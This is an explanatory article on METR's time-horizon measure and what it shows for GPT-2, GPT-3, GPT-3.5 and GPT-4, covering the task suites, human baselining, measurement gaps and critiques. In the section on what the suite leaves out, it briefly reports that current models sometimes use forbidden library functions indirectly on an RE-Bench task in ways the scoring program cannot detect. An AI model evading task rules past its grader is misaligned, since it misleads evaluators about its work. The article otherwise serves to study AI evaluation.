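# Measuring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 by the length of the tasks they can complete

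## What a time horizon is and where the GPT models fall

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in units of human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced the measure in March 2025 in a post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method and applies it to models going back six years. Kwa and colleagues presented the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The oldest model they measured, GPT-2, has a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4, released four years later, has a horizon of about five minutes.

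GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 belong to a series of language models made by the American company OpenAI. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It has 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages. It continues whatever text a user gives it and does little else. GPT-3, from May 2020, keeps the same basic design but has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 is a group of improved successors that dates from March 2022, and it powered the chatbot ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it late that year. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepts images as well as text, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

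The usual way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which each model gets a score. Each benchmark is useful for only a few years. In an interview with Daniel Filan (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*), David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, said that models typically do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until scores reach the ceiling. The tasks in a benchmark also tend to be of similar difficulty, which shortens the period in which it can rank models.

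No single task set in METR's results clearly separates all the GPT models. On HCAST, a collection of software and reasoning tasks that take people from about a minute to many hours, Kwa and colleagues report average success rates of 0% for GPT-3, 1% for GPT-3.5 and 23% for GPT-4. All three score zero on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. On SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), 66 single-step tasks that METR wrote to take people a few seconds each, GPT-2 gets 40%, GPT-3 65%, GPT-3.5 95% and GPT-4 98%, and several later models get everything right. SWAA therefore separates GPT-2 from GPT-3 but puts only three points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are 22 points apart on HCAST.

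Before METR's measure, describing progress over many years meant lining up different benchmarks and judging by eye how much harder the newer ones were. Rein called this messy because people come to it with different prior views. Some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were also filtered to remove questions that the best models of the day could already answer. Kwa and colleagues object that such filtering biases any comparison between models and people.

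### The definition and the four values

METR places tasks of very different lengths on one scale by measuring their human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon ("horizon" for short) is the human time at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model on each task about eight times, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes each model's curve with two fitted numbers, the horizon and a slope that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives an 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, by a factor of four to six for the models in the paper.

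The horizon is a point on a curve, and a model can succeed at tasks well beyond it. OpenAI's o3, for example, has a horizon of 110 minutes in the paper but succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours. The opening lines of *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes METR's values, loosely describe the horizon as "the longest task that the model can complete", though the page's method section describes it correctly.

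Difficulty is more commonly graded by how few people can answer a question than by how long it takes them. Filan raised a case with Rein where the two measures differ. A competent person may need a couple of minutes either to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand or to solve a simple differential equation, yet far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate expertise from difficulty. Models already solve olympiad mathematics but still fail at slightly complicated errands, and he hopes that task length gets closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative. If he is right, a model can know a great deal and still have a short time horizon, as seems true of GPT-4.

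The table gives the four horizons on TH1, METR's first task suite, which contains 170 tasks.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (TH1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |

METR's paper puts GPT-2 at 2 seconds, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes (a revised suite lowers the estimate to 3.5). The decimals for the three earlier models come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a teaching page that reproduces METR's data. Its entries for later models match METR's published figures, including 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 56 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's rounded values for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are 9 and 36 seconds. There is little reason to doubt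 that the page copied the decimals correctly, but the error bars are too wide for the decimals to be meaningful.

METR dates each model from the day its developer announced it, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR ran its tests, so METR instead tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent in performance. The dates METR uses for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are still those of the original models.

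In a note for METR nine months after the paper, one of its main authors wrote that the error bars on these values have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The same author wrote that whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds makes little difference to the slope of the long-run trend. That holds for a line through a dozen models, but in a direct comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4, a sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon becomes a sixfold error in the ratio.

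### What tasks of these lengths look like

The shortest example task that Kwa and colleagues give is to pick the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes a person three seconds. GPT-2's horizon is just below three seconds. Rein says that GPT-2 gets a similar question right, which is to pick the file most likely to have a password in it, with "credentials.txt" among the options. He would bet that some earlier models could too, but METR tested no models older than GPT-2.

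Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, which is beyond the horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's horizon falls between that and the nine minutes it takes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Rein's example of a task in this range is writing a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. Extrapolating back from the trend, he guessed that models began to manage such tasks around the time of GPT-4.

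None of the four models can complete the longer tasks on the scale even half the time. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another when the conversion rules appear only implicitly, in example files. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies on past data, with the goal of making it 30 times faster, by writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the easiest meaningful step of a real software project takes about ten minutes. They put the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects at about an hour, which is longer than the time horizon of any model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

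### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a model's two-hour time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work unattended. METR explains this in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current values. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

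METR also counts a task as long only if the work can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR means tasks more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

Two tasks can take a person equally long and differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average over kinds of task as well as over repeated attempts. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on TH1 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So GPT-4's five-minute horizon did not mean that a user could safely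 hand it any five-minute job. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to the author's note for METR.

METR measures the horizon on software tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that have clear instructions and that a program can grade. It applied the method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). According to the author's note, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a software horizon of about two hours, but the same note puts its horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

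The comparison is also limited to people new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires. A colleague who already knows the code might need far less time for the same job.

### Where the idea came from, and why METR went back to 2019

Kwa and colleagues at METR credit the idea of rating AI by task length to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 suggested measuring general capability by the length of time over which an AI outperforms most human experts at most tasks. Ngo's "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) beats most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours, about 167, to spend on a task. Kwa and colleagues also cite 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which related the computing power for training AI models to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would need to do to have transformative effects.

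METR added a measurement by using a weaker standard than Ngo's. Ngo's test requires an AI to outperform most experts at most tasks, while METR's requires it to succeed half the time on a particular collection of software tasks. GPT-4's time horizon therefore does not make it a "five-minute AGI". Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction about their own forecasts, which concern AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks.

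METR added the older models late in the project to fix a weakness in its data. It had started with nine models from 2023 and 2024, which it ran only on HCAST and RE-Bench, and found that their time horizons doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide because the series covered only two years and about five doublings, and only two of the models, both versions of GPT-4, dated from 2023. When METR dropped those two, the doubling time fell to about three months, which gives a very different forecast a few years out.

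HCAST could not extend the trend to earlier models, because its shortest tasks take humans about a minute and models before GPT-4 score close to zero on it. METR therefore wrote the SWAA tasks, the shortest of which take humans under two seconds, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With those three models included, the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

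## Choosing tasks that reach from one second to a day

METR built TH1 from its new SWAA items and two existing benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST and RE-Bench were made for AI agents, models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single questions about software work | The right answer |
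| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | A correct result, or a score above a threshold |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering | The average score of people who worked 7 to 9 hours |

METR's paper puts the upper end of the range of task lengths at 30 hours, while METR's later comparison of different fields puts it at 16. The difference doesn't matter for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4, because their horizons are far below both figures.

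### HCAST and RE-Bench

HCAST stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks in TH1 belong to 46 families of similar tasks. For example, making a three-by-three crossword and making a five-by-five one are in the same family. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

Each HCAST task has instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Many of these programs give only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR manually sets the minimum score that counts as a success. Every task can be done by typing commands into a text terminal. Kwa and colleagues report that people completed each task at least once, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient.

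Most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic work for someone with a few years of experience. METR did not try to make them as hard as possible, but it did have current models in mind. One of the paper's main authors writes in a note for METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. A collection built this way for the agents of 2024 and 2025 therefore contains little that a model from 2020 could do.

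In his interview with Filan, Rein gave several reasons for focusing on software. The dangers that worry METR most depend on AI systems being good at software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers also put much of their effort into these areas. Finally, a program that checks code is far easier to write than one that judges whether a short story is good.

RE-Bench tasks are open-ended. The goal is to get the best possible score in eight hours, for example by making a training script run faster or by repairing a language model whose table of word representations has been scrambled. Two of the seven tasks use older GPT models. One is to turn GPT-2 into a good chatbot, and the other is to write a program that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems. Because everyone gets the same eight hours, METR sets the difficulty through the score required to pass. Every GPT model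 up to the original GPT-4 scores zero, so RE-Bench has little influence on their horizons.

### How METR built SWAA

SWAA is the only set on which GPT-2 or GPT-3 has any recorded success, so their horizons rest on these 66 items. The items fall into five families:

- File selection: pick the file that has a certain property, or the right one to read in a given situation.
- Alert triage: decide which team at a company should investigate an alert.
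- Request routing: decide what action to take in response to a request.
- Code completion: fill in a single word of code.
- Arithmetic: solve a simple sum, either on its own or in a word problem with a software theme.

The first three families are multiple choice. The password question that GPT-2 gets right is a file-selection item: "Which file is most likely to have a password in it?" The options are credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe.

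METR wrote its own set of easy questions, SWAA, because the existing benchmarks that Kwa and colleagues mention test skills that do not apply directly to software engineering. Those benchmarks are LAMBADA, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the author's note for METR, SWAA is a lower-quality benchmark than GSM8K, but good enough for estimating a trend over six years.

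To avoid fitting the questions to the models, METR wrote every SWAA item before it saw any model attempt one, and it developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. The prompt matters a lot for a model like GPT-2, which only continues text, so METR puts solved examples before the question to make an answer the natural continuation. If METR had tried out prompts on the SWAA items, it could have picked the wording that happened to produce the best scores.

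The precautions do not control the general difficulty of the tasks. METR aimed for tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it must have had some idea of what those models could do. Other people might have written harder three-second questions, which would have made GPT-2's measured horizon shorter.

METR first wrote 71 items, then dropped five because more than one baseliner (a person whose timed attempt helps to set a task's length) failed them. This probably removed some badly worded questions, but it may also have raised the models' scores slightly, since a question that confuses experts is likely to confuse a model too. The effect is small. If GPT-2 had failed all five, its score would have fallen from 40% to about 37%.

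Guessing matters more, because a model that picks at random gets a quarter of the four-option questions right. METR timed each multiple-choice item four times and each fill-in item three times, for a total of 249 attempts. If all those attempts were on the final 66 items, then 51 items are multiple-choice and 15 are fill-in, and pure guessing would score about 19%. Part of GPT-2's 40% is therefore luck. Kwa and colleagues do not correct for this. They say guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results.

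Outsiders can check little of SWAA. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists only one of the 66 items as public. It keeps the rest private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the scores of newer models but makes no difference to GPT-2, because OpenAI trained it years before SWAA existed.

### The gap between seconds and minutes

SWAA items cluster between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, with very few tasks in between. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons in that range.

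GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds and GPT-3's of 8.9 seconds both fall among the SWAA tasks, so METR has tasks on either side of them. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where METR has very little data. GPT-3.5 gets nearly every SWAA task right and nearly every HCAST task wrong, so its success rate must pass 50% somewhere between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, a sixteenfold range. METR's curve falls smoothly and symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, so it places the crossing somewhere towards the middle of that range, whose midpoint on that scale is one minute. The 36-second figure is therefore mostly interpolation, and few tasks could rule out 20 seconds or two minutes.

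GPT-4's estimate of 5.4 minutes is better supported, but it is near the lower end of the range where HCAST tasks are plentiful, so METR has many longer tasks for GPT-4 to fail but few slightly shorter ones for it to pass. The revised estimate of 3.5 minutes is just inside the gap. The 73 tasks that METR (2026) added for TH1.1 all come from HCAST, whose tasks start at about a minute, so they can't have filled the lower part of the gap. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite.

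With so few tasks, a horizon also depends on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty in its results. The kind of task changes along with the length at the gap between SWAA and HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that success rates jump there, even though their curve fits fairly well overall. One would expect such a jump if HCAST tasks were harder for models for some reason besides their length.

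### Do one-second questions and one-hour jobs measure the same ability?

METR argues that short and long tasks belong on a single scale because long work contains short steps. Kwa and colleagues observe that intellectual work consists partly of single actions that take less than a minute. They chose the SWAA items to represent actions that people need both in ordinary software work and in the suite's longer tasks. For example, someone fixing a bug repeatedly decides which file to open next. A model that makes each such choice correctly 65% of the time, GPT-3's score on SWAA, would get ten in a row right only about 1% of the time.

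In follow-up work that Rein described to Filan, Toby Ord assumed that an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal error for each minute a task would take a human. Under that assumption, a success rate on short tasks implies a horizon. If a typical SWAA item takes five seconds, GPT-4's 98% success rate on these items implies that its chance of success would fall to half after about 2.9 minutes. This is reasonably close to the 3.5 and 5.4 minutes that METR found with much longer tasks.

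The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single SWAA item changes the score by 1.5 percentage points. A score of 97% would imply a horizon of 1.9 minutes, 99% would imply 5.7 minutes, and a perfect score would imply no limit. The same calculation gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 68 seconds, nearly twice METR's figure. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the comparison would be nearly circular, because their measured horizons come from SWAA.

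METR's trend for 2023 to 2025 uses no SWAA tasks, so it provides another check on them. Its doubling time is 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full series, a difference within the margin of error. Extrapolating back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes at 172 days per doubling gives about half a second at GPT-2's release, while SWAA gave 2.4 seconds. A fivefold difference is modest for an extrapolation over four years with no data, but the figures could be close by chance, because progress may not have been steady before 2023.

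The argument against a single scale is that choosing an answer from a list takes no planning, no tools and no recovery from mistakes. GPT-4 was weak in these areas on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs of GPT-4's November 2023 version by what went wrong. In 12, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. It abandoned the task too early in 8 and chose a bad plan or the wrong tool in 4. Only 6 failures came from faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, the kinds of mistake that a SWAA item might reveal.

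Tools also help explain why GPT-3 scores zero on HCAST. A model acts through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results, and it must write its commands in a format the scaffold can read. GPT-3's stand-in, davinci-002, got the format wrong even after a reminder. It might have failed both one-minute and one-hour tasks for this reason, regardless of their length.

METR's rule that a long task can't be split into independent pieces supports the same conclusion, because a SWAA item is a single step that doesn't depend on any earlier one. Epoch AI makes a related point about real jobs, suggesting that so many ten-minute tasks remain unautomated partly because they come in bundles that are hard to separate.

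METR's shortest tasks are also in tension with Rein's hope of separating difficulty from expertise. Kwa and colleagues describe their tasks of under a minute as measuring knowledge relevant to professional software engineering, so these tasks mostly measure what a model knows.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay critical of METR's measure, goes further and questions whether time can serve as a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult physically, socially or scientifically, and according to the essay, there is no reason why hours should put all of these on one scale. One reader replied that METR found an empirical trend, which can be useful without a first-principles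 explanation.

That reply works better for a forecast than for a comparison of two particular models. A forecaster mainly needs the trend to continue, but someone who wants to know how much better GPT-4 is than GPT-2 needs seconds on SWAA and minutes on HCAST to be the same kind of quantity. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the skills in SWAA are necessary but not sufficient for longer tasks. That is enough to rank the four models, but the size of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less certain. Between those two models, METR's evidence shifts from answering questions to carrying out jobs, so some of the ninefold difference in their horizons may reflect GPT-4's ability to use tools at all.

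### What the suite leaves out

Real work usually involves other people, but no task in TH1 requires a model to cooperate, negotiate or compete with another agent, and none includes a back-and-forth with a human. The closest are five tasks in which the model writes code that has to withstand an adversary. The author's note for METR points out that this lack of interaction makes very long horizons hard to interpret. If an AI had a three-year horizon, these tasks wouldn't show whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the regular feedback a manager gives an employee.

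In TH1, files and programs also generally change only when the model changes them, whereas a real codebase may change while someone is working on it. A single mistake is also unlikely to ruin an attempt. Kwa and colleagues contrast their tasks with chess, where one blunder can lose the game, and say they avoided unforgiving tasks partly because human attempts at them would cost more. Few HCAST tasks and no SWAA tasks require a model to ration a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses.

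The largest omission is work that a program can't score. An automatic score requires someone to decide in advance exactly what a good result is, which removes much of the judgement the work would otherwise need. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all tell the model what to do, and real work often begins with finding that out. Scoring programs can also miss rule violations. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions of a programming library, and current models sometimes use them indirectly in ways the program can't detect, though METR says this has no meaningful effect on its results.

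METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests of an AI agent's work on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects with a manual review of the same work. The agent performed substantially worse under the manual review. METR suspects that this gap partly explains why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a separate METR trial, on tasks that often took about an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour.

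*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that tasks with automatic scores make AI look more capable than it is, because developers can train a model on anything a program can check. This is a serious concern for recent models, which developers train heavily on such tasks. It should matter much less for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned by predicting ordinary text.

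## Timing people on the tasks

Every horizon depends on how METR timed people. One timed human attempt at a task is a baseline. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful baselines, which for three attempts means multiplying the times and taking the cube root. Suppose three people take 10, 10 and 80 minutes:

- Ordinary mean: (10 + 10 + 80) ÷ 3 ≈ 33 minutes
- Geometric mean: ∛(10 × 10 × 80) = 20 minutes

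One slow attempt can raise the ordinary mean far above the time most people needed, but it affects the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, so a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. The geometric mean also predicts models' success better. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that ordinary means would make the average times about 25% longer.

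### The baselines and the people behind them

TH1 uses over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The 249 SWAA baselines lasted only seconds each, so nearly all the hours come from the other 558. Those were people's attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and they averaged about four and a half hours each.

Even so, METR has little data on each task. The 286 successful HCAST baselines cover 76 tasks, an average of fewer than four per task. METR had no successful baselines for the other 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their length from how long similar tasks had taken and from test runs in which people had not followed the strict rules for baselines. According to the author's note for METR, writing tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive, so the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

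About 12% of the task lengths in TH1 are estimates. In the revised suite, TH1.1, the share is 29% of 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Long tasks are the most likely to have estimated lengths, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A consistent error in the lengths of long tasks would distort the newest horizons but not the older ones, making it harder to tell whether progress sped up in 2025. It would matter much less for GPT-4, whose horizon is a few minutes.

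The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and discarded HCAST attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. Contractors earned bonuses for completing an HCAST task and for finishing it faster than other baseliners.

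### Seconds and minutes on different clocks

METR timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks. Its usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds, so it used a custom web app instead. The timer started after the employee had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose a response, so the recorded time covers only reading the question and answering it. Employees had one try at each multiple-choice question, which ruled out repeated guessing, but they could keep trying a fill-in question until they found the answer or skipped it.

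On HCAST, the clock also ran while contractors read the instructions, which range from a sentence or two to several paragraphs, and while they worked out how to submit their work. Kwa and colleagues watched the recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic.

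The mismatch makes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 look larger than it would if both were timed the same way. GPT-2's 2.4 seconds include only answering time, while GPT-4's 5.4 minutes include a good deal of preparation. Taking a quarter off GPT-4's horizon leaves about 4 minutes, and taking off three quarters leaves about 80 seconds, so the overhead could inflate the ratio between the two models' horizons by a factor of 1.3 to 4.

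The upper figure is probably too high. Understanding what someone wants is part of any job, and a SWAA time also includes reading the question. Models also have to follow the instructions and the submission procedure. Only the overhead from METR's particular set-up is an artefact, and the 50 recordings don't show how large it is.

Overhead that differs from task to task could also put short tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. If one six-minute task is mostly instructions and another is mostly work, they differ in difficulty despite taking the same time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that it hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises steadily elsewhere. Variable overhead could explain this pattern, whereas constant overhead would make difficulty rise faster by squeezing easy and hard tasks into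 a narrower range of times. They don't test whether reading time is the cause. GPT-4's horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes on both suites, so its exact value is less informative than it seems.

### Newcomers and maintainers

How long a task takes a person also depends on what they already know about the project. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. To see how much context matters, they took five recent issues (requests for a fix or improvement) from a repository of METR's own analysis code. They split one issue in two because it described two unrelated pieces of work.

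METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to resolve the issues, and gave the same issues to contractors. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's proposed change, from 0 if the solution needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 if they could accept it as it was. METR also tried using contractors as graders, but the contractors agreed with one another much less than the maintainers did.

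On the four tasks with times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One task was to fix a data pipeline that crashed when a program tried to save a chart to a location that didn't exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both got full marks. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the code relied on.

METR also gave the issues to the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their results were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. The clearest case is an issue that asked for simple comments in ten files, which the models never fully completed in about 30 attempts. This is what one would expect from the 93 minutes a contractor took. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, and by that measure all three models should have been able to do it, since the shortest horizon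 among them was GPT-4o's, at about nine minutes. The models had different difficulties from the contractors, though. They knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

A horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a skilled newcomer. If maintainers were faster on GPT-4's tasks by the same factor as on these issues, its 5.4-minute horizon would be between 18 seconds and about a minute in maintainer time. The correction for HCAST should be smaller, because METR designed its tasks to need little context, while the issues came from everyday work in an existing codebase and nobody had adapted them for outsiders. The comparison is also small. Two of the four contractor solutions didn't get full marks, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue.

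Context probably still has some effect on HCAST times, in the same direction as the reading overhead. Choosing the file most likely to contain a password requires no knowledge of a particular project, so GPT-2's horizon would be about the same whether newcomers or maintainers were timed, while GPT-4's would be shorter with maintainers.

The time a task takes also depends on the person's skill. Kwa and colleagues think their expert baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the measured times shorter. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still, according to the author's note for METR. A horizon is always relative to a particular kind of person, and horizons from other benchmarks may be based on a different kind. The annotated times in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are for engineers who have had a few hours to get to know the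 code.

### The attempts that METR leaves out

Employees failed only 13 of the 249 SWAA baselines, but almost half of the 558 longer baselines were unsuccessful. METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates a task's length. Suppose four people try a task, two finish it after one and two hours, and the other two give up after three. METR's method rates the task at 1.4 hours, even though half the people hadn't finished after three. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, so models that complete them get too little credit. The bias is strongest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of baseliners succeed, so Kwa and colleagues are less confident in those tasks' lengths.

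They ignore failures partly because a fuller method would need enough baselines on every task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time. They also argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted, and reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their ability. The pay scheme encouraged this, because contractors who doubted they would succeed at a task could make a quick guess or quit early, then move on to one with better expected earnings.

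METR's reasoning is sound when someone quits after ten minutes to look for easier paid work, but weaker when someone works for six hours and gets the wrong answer, since a model could fail in the same way. The author's note for METR describes survival analysis as a compromise. This statistical method would treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, which would increase the estimated task lengths.

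The contractors' failures sharply lower the time horizon that METR's method gives for people. Their pay covered up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should be around eight hours. But when Kwa and colleagues fitted the usual curve to the contractors' results, they got about 1.5 hours. Taken at face value, that figure means o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low, because many of the failures seem to result from the pay scheme.

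The low human figure matters when comparing models with people directly. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a "human-level" horizon, which compares models with METR's human baselines. Its results depend on how hard the contractors tried, because a contractor who gives up early makes every model look closer to human level.

Leaving out people's failed attempts biases the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4 in the opposite direction from the reading overhead. People rarely failed SWAA items, so counting failures would barely change GPT-2's horizon, but it would increase the estimated length of some HCAST tasks and therefore GPT-4's horizon. The effect should be smaller for GPT-4 than for recent models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks that people failed most often.

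### Noise in the human times

Two competent people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimated this variation in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. It treated each baseline as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successful baselines to measure how much that factor varies. About 80% of single attempts are within a factor of roughly three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, METR used tasks for which someone had written down an estimate before any contractor completed them. About 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

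Averaging several attempts at a task reduces the error in its estimated length. Based on METR's figures, 80% of task lengths estimated from four successful baselines should be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true value. The length of a task with one baseline or none is far less certain.

Independent errors of this kind largely cancel out over many tasks. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, and this had minimal impact on the results, according to the author's note for METR. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a threefold error leaves most tasks in roughly the right order. The results also largely held when the team repeated the analysis with only the fastest baseline for each task, and then with only the slowest.

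Noise in the recorded times distorts the results more at the ends of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include several whose times came out too long by chance, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to measure this effect by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction would lower the horizons of the best models of early 2026 by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. GPT-4 is well away from the long end of the scale. When METR capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and those of older models changed less.

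GPT-2 is near the opposite end, where the same kind of chance error would make the shortest tasks look too short and GPT-2 look too weak. The correction doesn't cover this error, because METR assumed that the SWAA times contain no noise. That assumption is reasonable in a study of recent models, whose horizons hardly depend on SWAA. It leaves the error in GPT-2's horizon unmeasured, although the web app should have kept that error small.

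METR's published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. At least one outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, does the same. Its author, who didn't have all the raw data, warns that ignoring uncertainty in the human times makes the reanalysis's intervals too narrow and could matter a great deal.

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis allows for the small number of baselines per task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

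| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
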